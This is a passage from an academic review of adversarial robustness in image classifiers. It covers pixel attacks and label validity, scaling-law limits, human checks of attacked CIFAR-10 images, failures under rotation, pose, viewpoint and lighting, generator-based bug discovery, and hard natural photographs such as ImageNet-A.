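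Networks have this weakness even without adversarial training. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. They trace this partly to the usual cross-entropy loss. This might happen because, when two features both identify a class in the training data, a network can reach a low loss with one of them without using the other. An attacker can then change the unused feature freely.

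In a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues searched for images within the usual size limits whose true class had changed. Networks adversarially trained to withstand perturbations of that size were more vulnerable to such images than undefended networks. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) treats excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity as a trade-off, and the brightness example shows how it arises. If the allowed range around one picture includes a picture of another class, a classifier that gives the same answer over the whole range must be wrong about one of them.

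A mathematical proof of robustness guarantees that a network's prediction stays constant within the perturbation limit, which is the wrong behaviour wherever the true class changes. Robust accuracy has the same problem because the test assumes that every image within the limit keeps its original label. When the class does change, the test counts the correct prediction as an error and the original label as correct.

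### Checking the label at larger limits

Addepalli and colleagues tried to train with perturbations of size 16/255 without forcing the original label onto images it no longer fits. Their example is a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack of this size on a robust network. Standard adversarial training would still train the network to classify it as "frog". Many other changes of the same size leave the class clear, so they wanted the network to keep its prediction under those changes but remain sensitive to the rest.

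Asking people to check millions of images during training is impossible, so the method relies on two substitutes. The limit grows during training. Up to 12/255, every altered image keeps its original label. After that, training alternates between two kinds of step:

- In one, the attack looks for a high loss but pays a penalty for visible change. The network should give the result the same answer as the clean image.
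- In the other, the attack is unrestricted. The target is a mixture of the network's answer for the clean image and its answer for a version altered even more strongly.

The penalty uses LPIPS, which compares two images by the values they produce inside a network. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS distinguished the two kinds of change only if that network was adversarially trained. The second kind of step works because a strong attack on a robust network tends to add features of the wrong class to the image. If the network classifies the strongly altered frog as mostly "deer", the target for the milder version becomes part frog and part deer.

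| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Attacks of 8/255 | Gradient-free attacks of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without extra data | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| With label checks | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% |

For attacks of 16/255, the main test uses random search instead of gradients, because random search more often leaves the image's class unchanged. The improvement at 8/255 is more convincing, since it holds against the strongest standard attacks and barely reduces accuracy on clean images.

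On a smaller network, removing the two checks lowered clean accuracy from 80.2% to 77.2% but raised accuracy under gradient attacks of 16/255 from 22.7% to 24.9%. Addepalli and colleagues can reasonably say that some of those attacked images no longer showed their original class, so assigning them to it is not an advantage. But both checks depend on networks, and the network being trained supplies the mixed labels. If it mistakes a frog for a deer when people would still recognise the frog, the method accepts the mistake. Only a test with people could show how often that happens.

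They also found that the safe distance depends on contrast. In the low-contrast pictures they looked at, attacks of 16/255 changed the apparent class, but high-contrast pictures kept their class even at larger limits. The advantage of their method grew with the contrast of the test images, which fits the idea that the method improves robustness mainly where the attack doesn't change the label. The effect of contrast is also a practical reason to set the limit separately for each image.

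### What raised robust accuracy

The choice of distance accounts for only a small part of the progress since 2017. Larger networks and more training images have contributed much more. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares training methods on the same small network, and on CIFAR-10 a 2020 method reaches 50.1% robust accuracy while a 2023 method reaches 49.4%.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers generate more with diffusion models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this can go. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the kind used for language models:

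L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, E and the two exponents come from the measurements. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

According to the formula, the best use of a given amount of computation, with good synthetic images, is to increase the network and the dataset at about the same rate. The previous record holder's network was too large for its dataset. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, about one point higher. A larger run, on 500 million samples, reached a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.7%. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with perturbations limited to 8/255. One network trained only on synthetic images still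 reached 71.7%, so the original photographs were hardly needed once the generator had learned from them.

Adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and finds a substantial loss. The CIFAR-10 networks it covers for the 8/255 limit have robust accuracies of 27 to 64% and clean accuracies of 82 to 94%. Some robust networks match the clean accuracy of ordinary ones, but only for L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. That limit is much easier to meet, because a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74. Extra training data, the main source of progress on CIFAR-10, has played little part on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust networks in the comparison used none.

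Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computation is used, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as a step of ordinary training, because the attack on every image takes ten steps of its own. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction is very uncertain because it extrapolates nearly a billion times beyond the data, and it covers only one family of networks. But it raises the possibility that the remaining 10% of the attacked test images have no right answer.

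### Adversarial images and human viewers

Several experiments had already shown that adversarial images can affect people. In their review of this work, Bartoldson and colleagues distinguish attacks on ordinary networks from attacks on robust ones. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) attacked ordinary networks, and the resulting images misled people only when viewing time was limited. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that adversarial images can influence people's choices. These effects were small, which fits the everyday experience that a viewer with enough time sees the original class.

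Attacks on robust networks affect people much more than attacks on ordinary networks. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) altered high-resolution ImageNet photographs with L2 perturbations of a size that researchers often assume people will barely notice. People misclassified the altered images more often when the attacked network was robust, and extra viewing time did not always help them recover the correct class. This would be expected if robust training removes the faint patterns that only networks respond to, so that an attacker has to change features that people also use. In experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, some of the most robust networks likewise turned noise into recognisable animals.

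Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether this affects the CIFAR-10 benchmark itself. Their best network had mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team sorted the attacked versions of these images into the ten classes and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then did the same with the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues do not mention a time limit.

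| Viewer | Attacked images labelled correctly, of 2,629 | Accuracy on all 10,000, if correct on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, on average | about 64% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 85.3% |

The three people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, and each did at least 21% worse. The attack made the images harder for people too, although it changed no pixel value by more than 8/255, a size that Addepalli and colleagues had treated as imperceptible on CIFAR-10. The network under attack may help explain the disagreement, because an attacker can fool a weaker network with patterns that mean nothing to a person. Paiton and colleagues' ship that looked like a car at first glance also came from an attack on a robust network.

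To separate images that had lost their original class from those that viewers had mislabelled by mistake, Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four viewers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had produced a convincing picture of another class. The rest showed no clear object. If people no longer recognize a horse in an altered horse image, it is not a hard positive, and training on it with its old label teaches the network an error. Preliminary checks suggest that attacks during training also produce such images.

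The figure of 90.5% closely matches the predicted ceiling of about 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as evidence that invalid images cause the ceiling. The match may be partly luck. The three people also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, which are only 32 by 32 pixels and include many of the hardest pictures in the test set. Those mistakes would account for roughly 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points of human error. However, the calculation may overstate human accuracy because it assumes that people would get all of the remaining 7,371 images right. The attacks also targeted the network, not the viewers, so 90.5% measures how often the class was still visible rather than how robust people are.

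Invalid images explain only part of the gap between networks and people. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The other 1,902 images the network misclassified, 72% of its errors under attack, still showed the original class by the study's own rule, so they are hard positives.

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest leaving invalid images out of the benchmark. That would need repeating for each new network, because an attack alters the same photograph differently depending on the network it targets. Attacks on a more robust network would probably also produce a larger share of invalid images, since the attacker would have fewer ways to cause an error without changing what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that can only produce valid images. PASS, the similarity score from 2016, was an early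 step toward such attacks, but it does not check the image's class.

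## Finding hard positives with renderers, image generators and photographs

Some hard positives differ from an easy picture by a change that could occur in the real world, such as a tilted camera, a new viewpoint or a different background. A few meaningful variables describe many of these changes, so researchers can map the angles or distances at which a classifier fails and estimate how often it fails. This is hardly possible in a space of 150,528 pixel values. The correct label is also easier to track, because an overturned bus is still a bus, although a viewer may no longer recognise it.

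### Rotations and shifts

The simplest searches only rotate and shift the image. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's size. They chose the rotation and shift at random, by taking the worst of ten random choices, by taking 200 gradient steps, or by trying all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks.

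| Rotation and shift | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of all 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

In a search for rotations and shifts that cause errors on photographs, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random guess. The loss over rotations and shifts has many low peaks, and gradient steps get stuck on them. The angles at which a single photograph is misclassified are scattered among angles at which it is classified correctly. For pixel attacks, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that runs from different starting points reached nearly the same loss.

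The errors are concentrated on certain images. A random change leaves 63.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly labelled. If every photograph were equally likely to fail and each try were independent, only about 1% would be labelled correctly on all ten tries, but 47.8% were. Engstrom and colleagues also found that most images failed at only a few grid points, while a sizeable minority failed at 20% or more.

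The full grid search still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet when each picture had a black margin wide enough to keep all of it visible after turning or shifting. The errors therefore don't arise only because part of the picture leaves the frame.

Adversarial training against pixel changes gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. Under the full grid search, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way was right on 6.0% of images, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, the pixel-robust network did worse than the ordinary one, at 1.2% compared with 26.0%. Combining pixel attacks with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

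### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Rotating a picture only turns it within its own plane. To rotate the object itself, researchers use a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a 3D model, a camera position and a set of lights. For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They first checked that rendering did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. In ordinary views, the ImageNet network Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of the rendered pictures correctly, slightly more than its accuracy on ImageNet photographs.

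They then placed each object at random positions and angles. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. High-confidence errors were spread almost evenly across all positions and angles, whereas correct answers clustered around a few orientations with the object close to the camera.

Some of the other 97% are not hard positives, because a random position can put the object so far away that it is tiny. Alcorn and colleagues call labelling an arbitrary pose ill-posed. Their test of small changes avoids most of this problem, because a person who recognises the starting picture should nearly always recognise the changed one. They started from poses that the network labelled correctly and changed one variable at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees for pitch (tipping forwards or backwards), 9 degrees for roll (tipping sideways)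 and 10 degrees for yaw (turning on the spot). Moving the object two pixels sideways could also cause an error.

The misclassified poses also transferred to other networks. AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. These rates are weak evidence of shared mistakes, because Inception-v3 itself fails on about 97% of random poses, and the other two networks probably do too. Agreement on the wrong label is better evidence. Out of 1,000 possible classes, ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 for 27.7% of the poses, and AlexNet did so for 10.1%.

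### A map of failures over viewpoint

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, drew maps that show where a network fails as the camera moves around an object. Each map takes four steps:

1. Place a 3D model, such as a cup, at the centre of the scene.
2. Choose a grid of camera positions. One variable is the direction around the object, from 0 to 360 degrees, and the other is the height of the camera, from 10 degrees below the horizontal to directly overhead. Steps of 3 degrees give about 4,000 viewpoints.
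3. Render a picture from each viewpoint and record the probability that the network gives to "cup".
4. Colour each point of the grid by that probability.

They did this for 100 3D models and four ImageNet networks, which took 1.6 million passes through the networks. Some maps had small patches of failure inside regions where the network was otherwise very confident. Inception-v3 had the clearest cases. Turning a teapot slightly lowered the network's confidence from 100% to almost zero, although people in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every direction.

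Such a patch may look isolated only because the map is a two-dimensional slice through a much larger space. A path outside the slice could join the patch to the rest of a wrong region, so the patches do not contradict the path experiments of Fawzi and colleagues, which found connected regions.

Several networks failed at the same viewpoints. Averaging the maps of ten cups across the networks left clear gaps at certain angles, and Hamdi and Ghanem suggest that ImageNet has few photographs of cups from those angles.

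The comparison between networks uses rectangles grown on the map, one from each of several starting points, and kept within the area where the network recognised the object reliably. The table gives their average size as a share of the map.

| Network | Average reliable rectangle | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| VGG-11 | 9.7% | 31.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.9% | 22.6% |

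Inception-v3 had the lowest error on ImageNet but also the smallest rectangles. ResNet-50's lead is less certain, because Hamdi and Ghanem used a ResNet's scores to decide which 3D models to include. The rectangles also leave out some parts of each map where the network succeeds, because one rectangle cannot cover an irregular region or several separate ones.

Alcorn and colleagues mapped pitch against roll for 15 four-wheeled vehicles, with distance and yaw fixed. Inception-v3 mislabelled all 15 at 83% of the sampled poses, and the map shows patches of correct answers against a background of failures. It probably differs from the other maps because of the choice of variables. Moving a camera around a cup keeps the cup upright, but most combinations of pitch and roll show a vehicle on its side, on its nose or upside down.

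Maps quickly become impractical as variables are added, so studies with more variables search near chosen images instead. A complete grid with 180 values for each of eight variables would have about 10¹⁸ pictures.

### Small changes of camera and light

Photographers rarely take pictures of overturned buses, so errors on them could simply reflect gaps in the training data. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) ruled out this explanation by rendering their own training data, about half a million pictures of objects from 11 categories. For each picture, they randomly drew the camera's position, direction, tilt and zoom from fixed ranges, and did the same for one to four lights. They used the same ranges for the test pictures, so no test view was rarer than any other.

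The search starts from a correctly labelled picture and explores nearby settings with an evolution strategy, which needs no gradient. The strategy tries a batch of small random changes, keeps the ones that bring the network closest to an error, and centres the next batch on them. The sizes in the table are percentages of each setting's full range. DeiT is a version of the vision transformer (ViT) designed to need less training data.

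| Network | Accuracy on new pictures | Errors found by moving the camera | Average camera change | Errors found by changing the light | Average light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% | 40% | 7.0% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% | 42% | 6.5% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.3% | 51% | 4.5% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.3% | 65% | 4.6% |

The networks' ordinary error rates help explain these errors, whereas gaps in the training views cannot. Among the seven networks in the study, the more accurate ones were almost always harder to attack by moving the camera. Madan and colleagues also found no region of camera positions where ResNet18's errors clustered. If a network mislabels a quarter of all pictures, and those pictures are spread throughout the range of settings, most correctly labelled pictures will have a mislabelled one nearby.

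Madan and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that most images lie close to the true boundary between classes and the network places that boundary slightly wrong. This fits their experiments on simple artificial data, where the errors lay next to the true boundary. It is less convincing for the rendered objects, because moving the camera never turns a chair into a table, so there is no true class boundary among the camera settings.

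With a renderer, the object in each picture is known, but a person might not be able to recognise it. Every object had the same plain material instead of its usual colours and textures, and some views could be hard for people too. But the two pictures in a pair differ so little that a person would probably find both equally hard.

Madan and colleagues ran a similar search on real photographs. They used a network that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position, and found new views of ImageNet photographs that ResNet18 and CLIP mislabelled. They left out blurred views, but acknowledge that they can't be sure the remaining ones resemble the training photographs.

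### Training on difficult views

Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images raised accuracy under the full grid search from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Engstrom and colleagues got better results by trying ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and training on the one with the highest loss. Accuracy rose to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet network kept its accuracy on unaltered photographs. Taking a vote among the network's predictions for several randomly rotated copies of each test image raised accuracy under the full search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

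Recognizing 3D objects from any angle is harder to learn. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on misclassified poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but for seven other objects of the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned how particular objects look from all sides, rather than how objects in general look when rotated. It was trained on only one 3D model per class, so a larger collection might give a better result.

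Madan and colleagues' experiments on artificial data suggest how large such a collection may need to be. The two classes filled separate cubes in a space of 20 or more dimensions, and networks classified new points with over 99% accuracy. In 100 dimensions, the search still found an error near every correctly labelled point it started from. Adding 20,000 of these errors to 100,000 training points made no difference. Networks became robust with enough ordinary training points, but they needed almost a hundred times as many in 100 dimensions as in 20.

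A network can also learn to create difficult training examples. *A-Fast-RCNN* (Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2017) applies this to object detection, in which a network finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. The detector turns every candidate box into a small grid of features, 6 by 6 cells in one version. A second network selects about a third of the cells to blank out, as if something stood in front of that part of the object. A third network imitates a change in the object's shape by rotating different groups of features by up to 10 degrees each. Without this limit, it could easily turn objects upside down. The second and third networks keep learning as the detector improves.

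Wang and colleagues measured the benefit on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object. Mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without false alarms, rose from 69.1 to 71.4. The occlusion network helped more when it kept learning alongside the detector. In tests with a smaller detector, the score was 57.0 with ordinary training, 57.3 with random cells blanked out, 57.5 with an occlusion network that had stopped learning, and 58.5 with one that kept learning.

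Mining existing photographs for hard examples worked about as well as generating occlusions and deformations. Generation scored higher on the 2007 benchmark (71.4 against 69.9) and slightly lower on the 2012 version (69.0 against 69.8). Combining one detector of each kind scored 71.7 on the 2012 version, more than combining two of the same kind, so the two methods seem to correct partly different errors.

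Nobody can check the labels of these generated examples by eye, because the altered features do not correspond to any picture. Some of the examples probably no longer belonged to their labelled class. When training hid the wheels of bicycles, the detector began to mistake a wheelchair for a bicycle.

### Searching with image generators

A renderer needs a 3D model of every object, but an image generator trained on photographs can draw almost anything. Several methods steer the generator towards images that a classifier gets wrong.

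One way to find hard positives is to search an image generator's latent space, which contains the lists of numbers that the generator turns into pictures. Stutz and colleagues did this to find adversarial examples on the manifold. Backpropagation through the generator gives the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to these numbers, so the search can change them instead of the pixels.

A second method uses a diffusion model. At each generation step, the gradient of the classifier's score for a wrong class can push the unfinished picture slightly towards that class, while the text prompt still specifies the right one. *NatADiff* steers pictures to where two classes meet. In both methods, the label becomes less certain as the push gets stronger. A generator that should draw a fly but is pushed towards "bee" may draw a bee, in which case the classifier is correct to answer "bee".

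Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, avoid this risk by not letting the classifier influence the drawing at all. Their method looks for descriptions of scenes in which a classifier fails unusually often:

1. Ask a generator for many pictures of a class, with a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier fails.
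2. Group similar failures and have a captioning model describe them.
3. Generate new pictures from each description, with the class still named in the prompt, and measure the failure rate again.
4. Shorten the description to the part that causes the failures.

They ignored confusions between closely related classes. The table shows what they found for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Pictures requested | Added description | All failures | Failures towards one wrong class |
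|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | none | 0.11% | 0.00022% (snow leopard) |
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.64% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | none | 0.48% | 0.0014% (bee) |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | none | 0.93% | 0.00047% (chainlink fence) |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% |

An engineer can learn something useful about the classifier from each description, such as that the classifier treats a flower as evidence for a bee. But finding rare failures takes a lot of pictures, and for the first row, it took 9.1 million to collect 20 cats labelled "snow leopard".

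Wiles and colleagues found that the generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time for unambiguous prompts, which is higher than the classifier's failure rate in four of the six rows. The generator may also share the classifier's associations and draw bees when the prompt mentions flowers. They therefore tried other sources, with 30 pictures for each prompt. With the generator DALL·E 2, the number of flies labelled "bee" rose from none to nine when the prompt described them on a flower. In real photographs from an internet search, it rose from none to two, and the number of crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" rose from none to four when they were in a net. The photographs are the best check, because people can see what they show, but a difference of two in 30 could easily be chance.

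The automatic search also misses failures. When the researchers themselves asked for Persian cats walking in the snow, the overall failure rate was 8.15%, far above the 0.64% for the green background. The generator is also biased. About 9% of its crayfish were blue, a colour that occurs in roughly one in 10,000 real ones.

Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 hard positives, all generated images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50 with different starting weights misclassified 78% of them. Networks pretrained on a much larger set of photographs misclassified 39 to 53%, so more varied training data may help with many of these images but not all.

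### Photographs that a network missed

Unaltered photographs can also be hard positives. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 of them in a test set called ImageNet-A. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and removed any that either of two ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly in at least one of ten crops. They also removed any for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter. A second filter limited how often the same misclassification could appear, leaving 1,452 photographs, from which people chose 80 clear ones.

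Graduate students checked every photograph for a single, clearly visible class. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their accuracy on the set was about 90%. Another network, DenseNet-121, got about 2% right, compared with at least 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Many errors seemed to come from the surroundings or from a similar shape. Networks associated snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds, and they variously labelled pictures of a swimming alligator "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". These scores are for networks available in 2019.

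Choosing photographs that one network missed makes that network look worse than it is. Suppose two networks each mislabel 20 out of 100 photographs, and 10 of these are the same. A test set of the 20 that the first network missed gives it a score of 0% and the second network 50%, although they are equally accurate. DenseNet-121's low score shows that the networks of that time shared most of these errors, but the strict filter also lowered the score by keeping only photographs on which ResNet-50 was far from right. A score on ImageNet-A is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often a network fails.

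*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as a set of crowdsourced photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The photographs were not selected because a network misclassified them. Errors on such a set show how much these variables matter in real photographs, where differences between rendered and real objects can't affect the result.

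### Easy questions that models missed

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) selected questions that multimodal models got wrong. These models answer written questions about text and pictures rather than sorting images into a fixed list of classes, and 42% of the questions have no picture. At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries. Four people then answered the question without tools, and it was kept only if at least three were right. After a further review for ambiguity, 136 questions remained, each with three close variants. People had answered these 136 with 90.8% accuracy.

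The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they answered 86% of the questions correctly on all 16 tries, four for each of a question's four versions. If each try had an independent 3% chance of error, that figure would be only about 60%, so the errors are concentrated on certain inputs, as they are with rotated photographs. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects.

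Kelly and colleagues point out that the exam is not a sample of everyday questions. Its selection is less unfair to particular models than ImageNet-A's, because 16 of the 18 models came out after data collection ended. Most of the pictures come from an image generator, so the results may not apply fully to photographs.

### Frequency and worst cases

A pixel attack finds an error close to almost every photograph, but random pixel changes of the same size hardly ever do. Random rotations and shifts, such as those a careless photographer might introduce, can cause nearly as many errors as ones chosen by an attacker. One random change of this kind raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 7% to 39%. The number of variables explains much of the difference between pixel changes and rotations and shifts, because the √n gap between random and well-chosen directions is about 55 for the pixel values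 of a CIFAR-10 image but only 1.7 for three variables.

A failure rate also depends on where the pictures come from. The ResNet-50 failed on 0.11% of generated Persian cats but on 16% of those in ImageNet's test photographs. For flies, the rates were 0.48% and 8%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator draws more typical pictures than photographers take. A renderer that places objects at random produced errors about 97% of the time, largely because it showed vehicles in poses that hardly ever occur on a road.

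These rates don't show how often a network would fail on images from a car's camera. To estimate that, researchers would have to weight each pose, background and kind of light by how often it occurs in traffic. A worst-case test needs no such weights because any error within the limit counts as a failure, however rare it is. Pixel attacks therefore give comparable results across networks but are a poor guide to how often a network fails in ordinary use.
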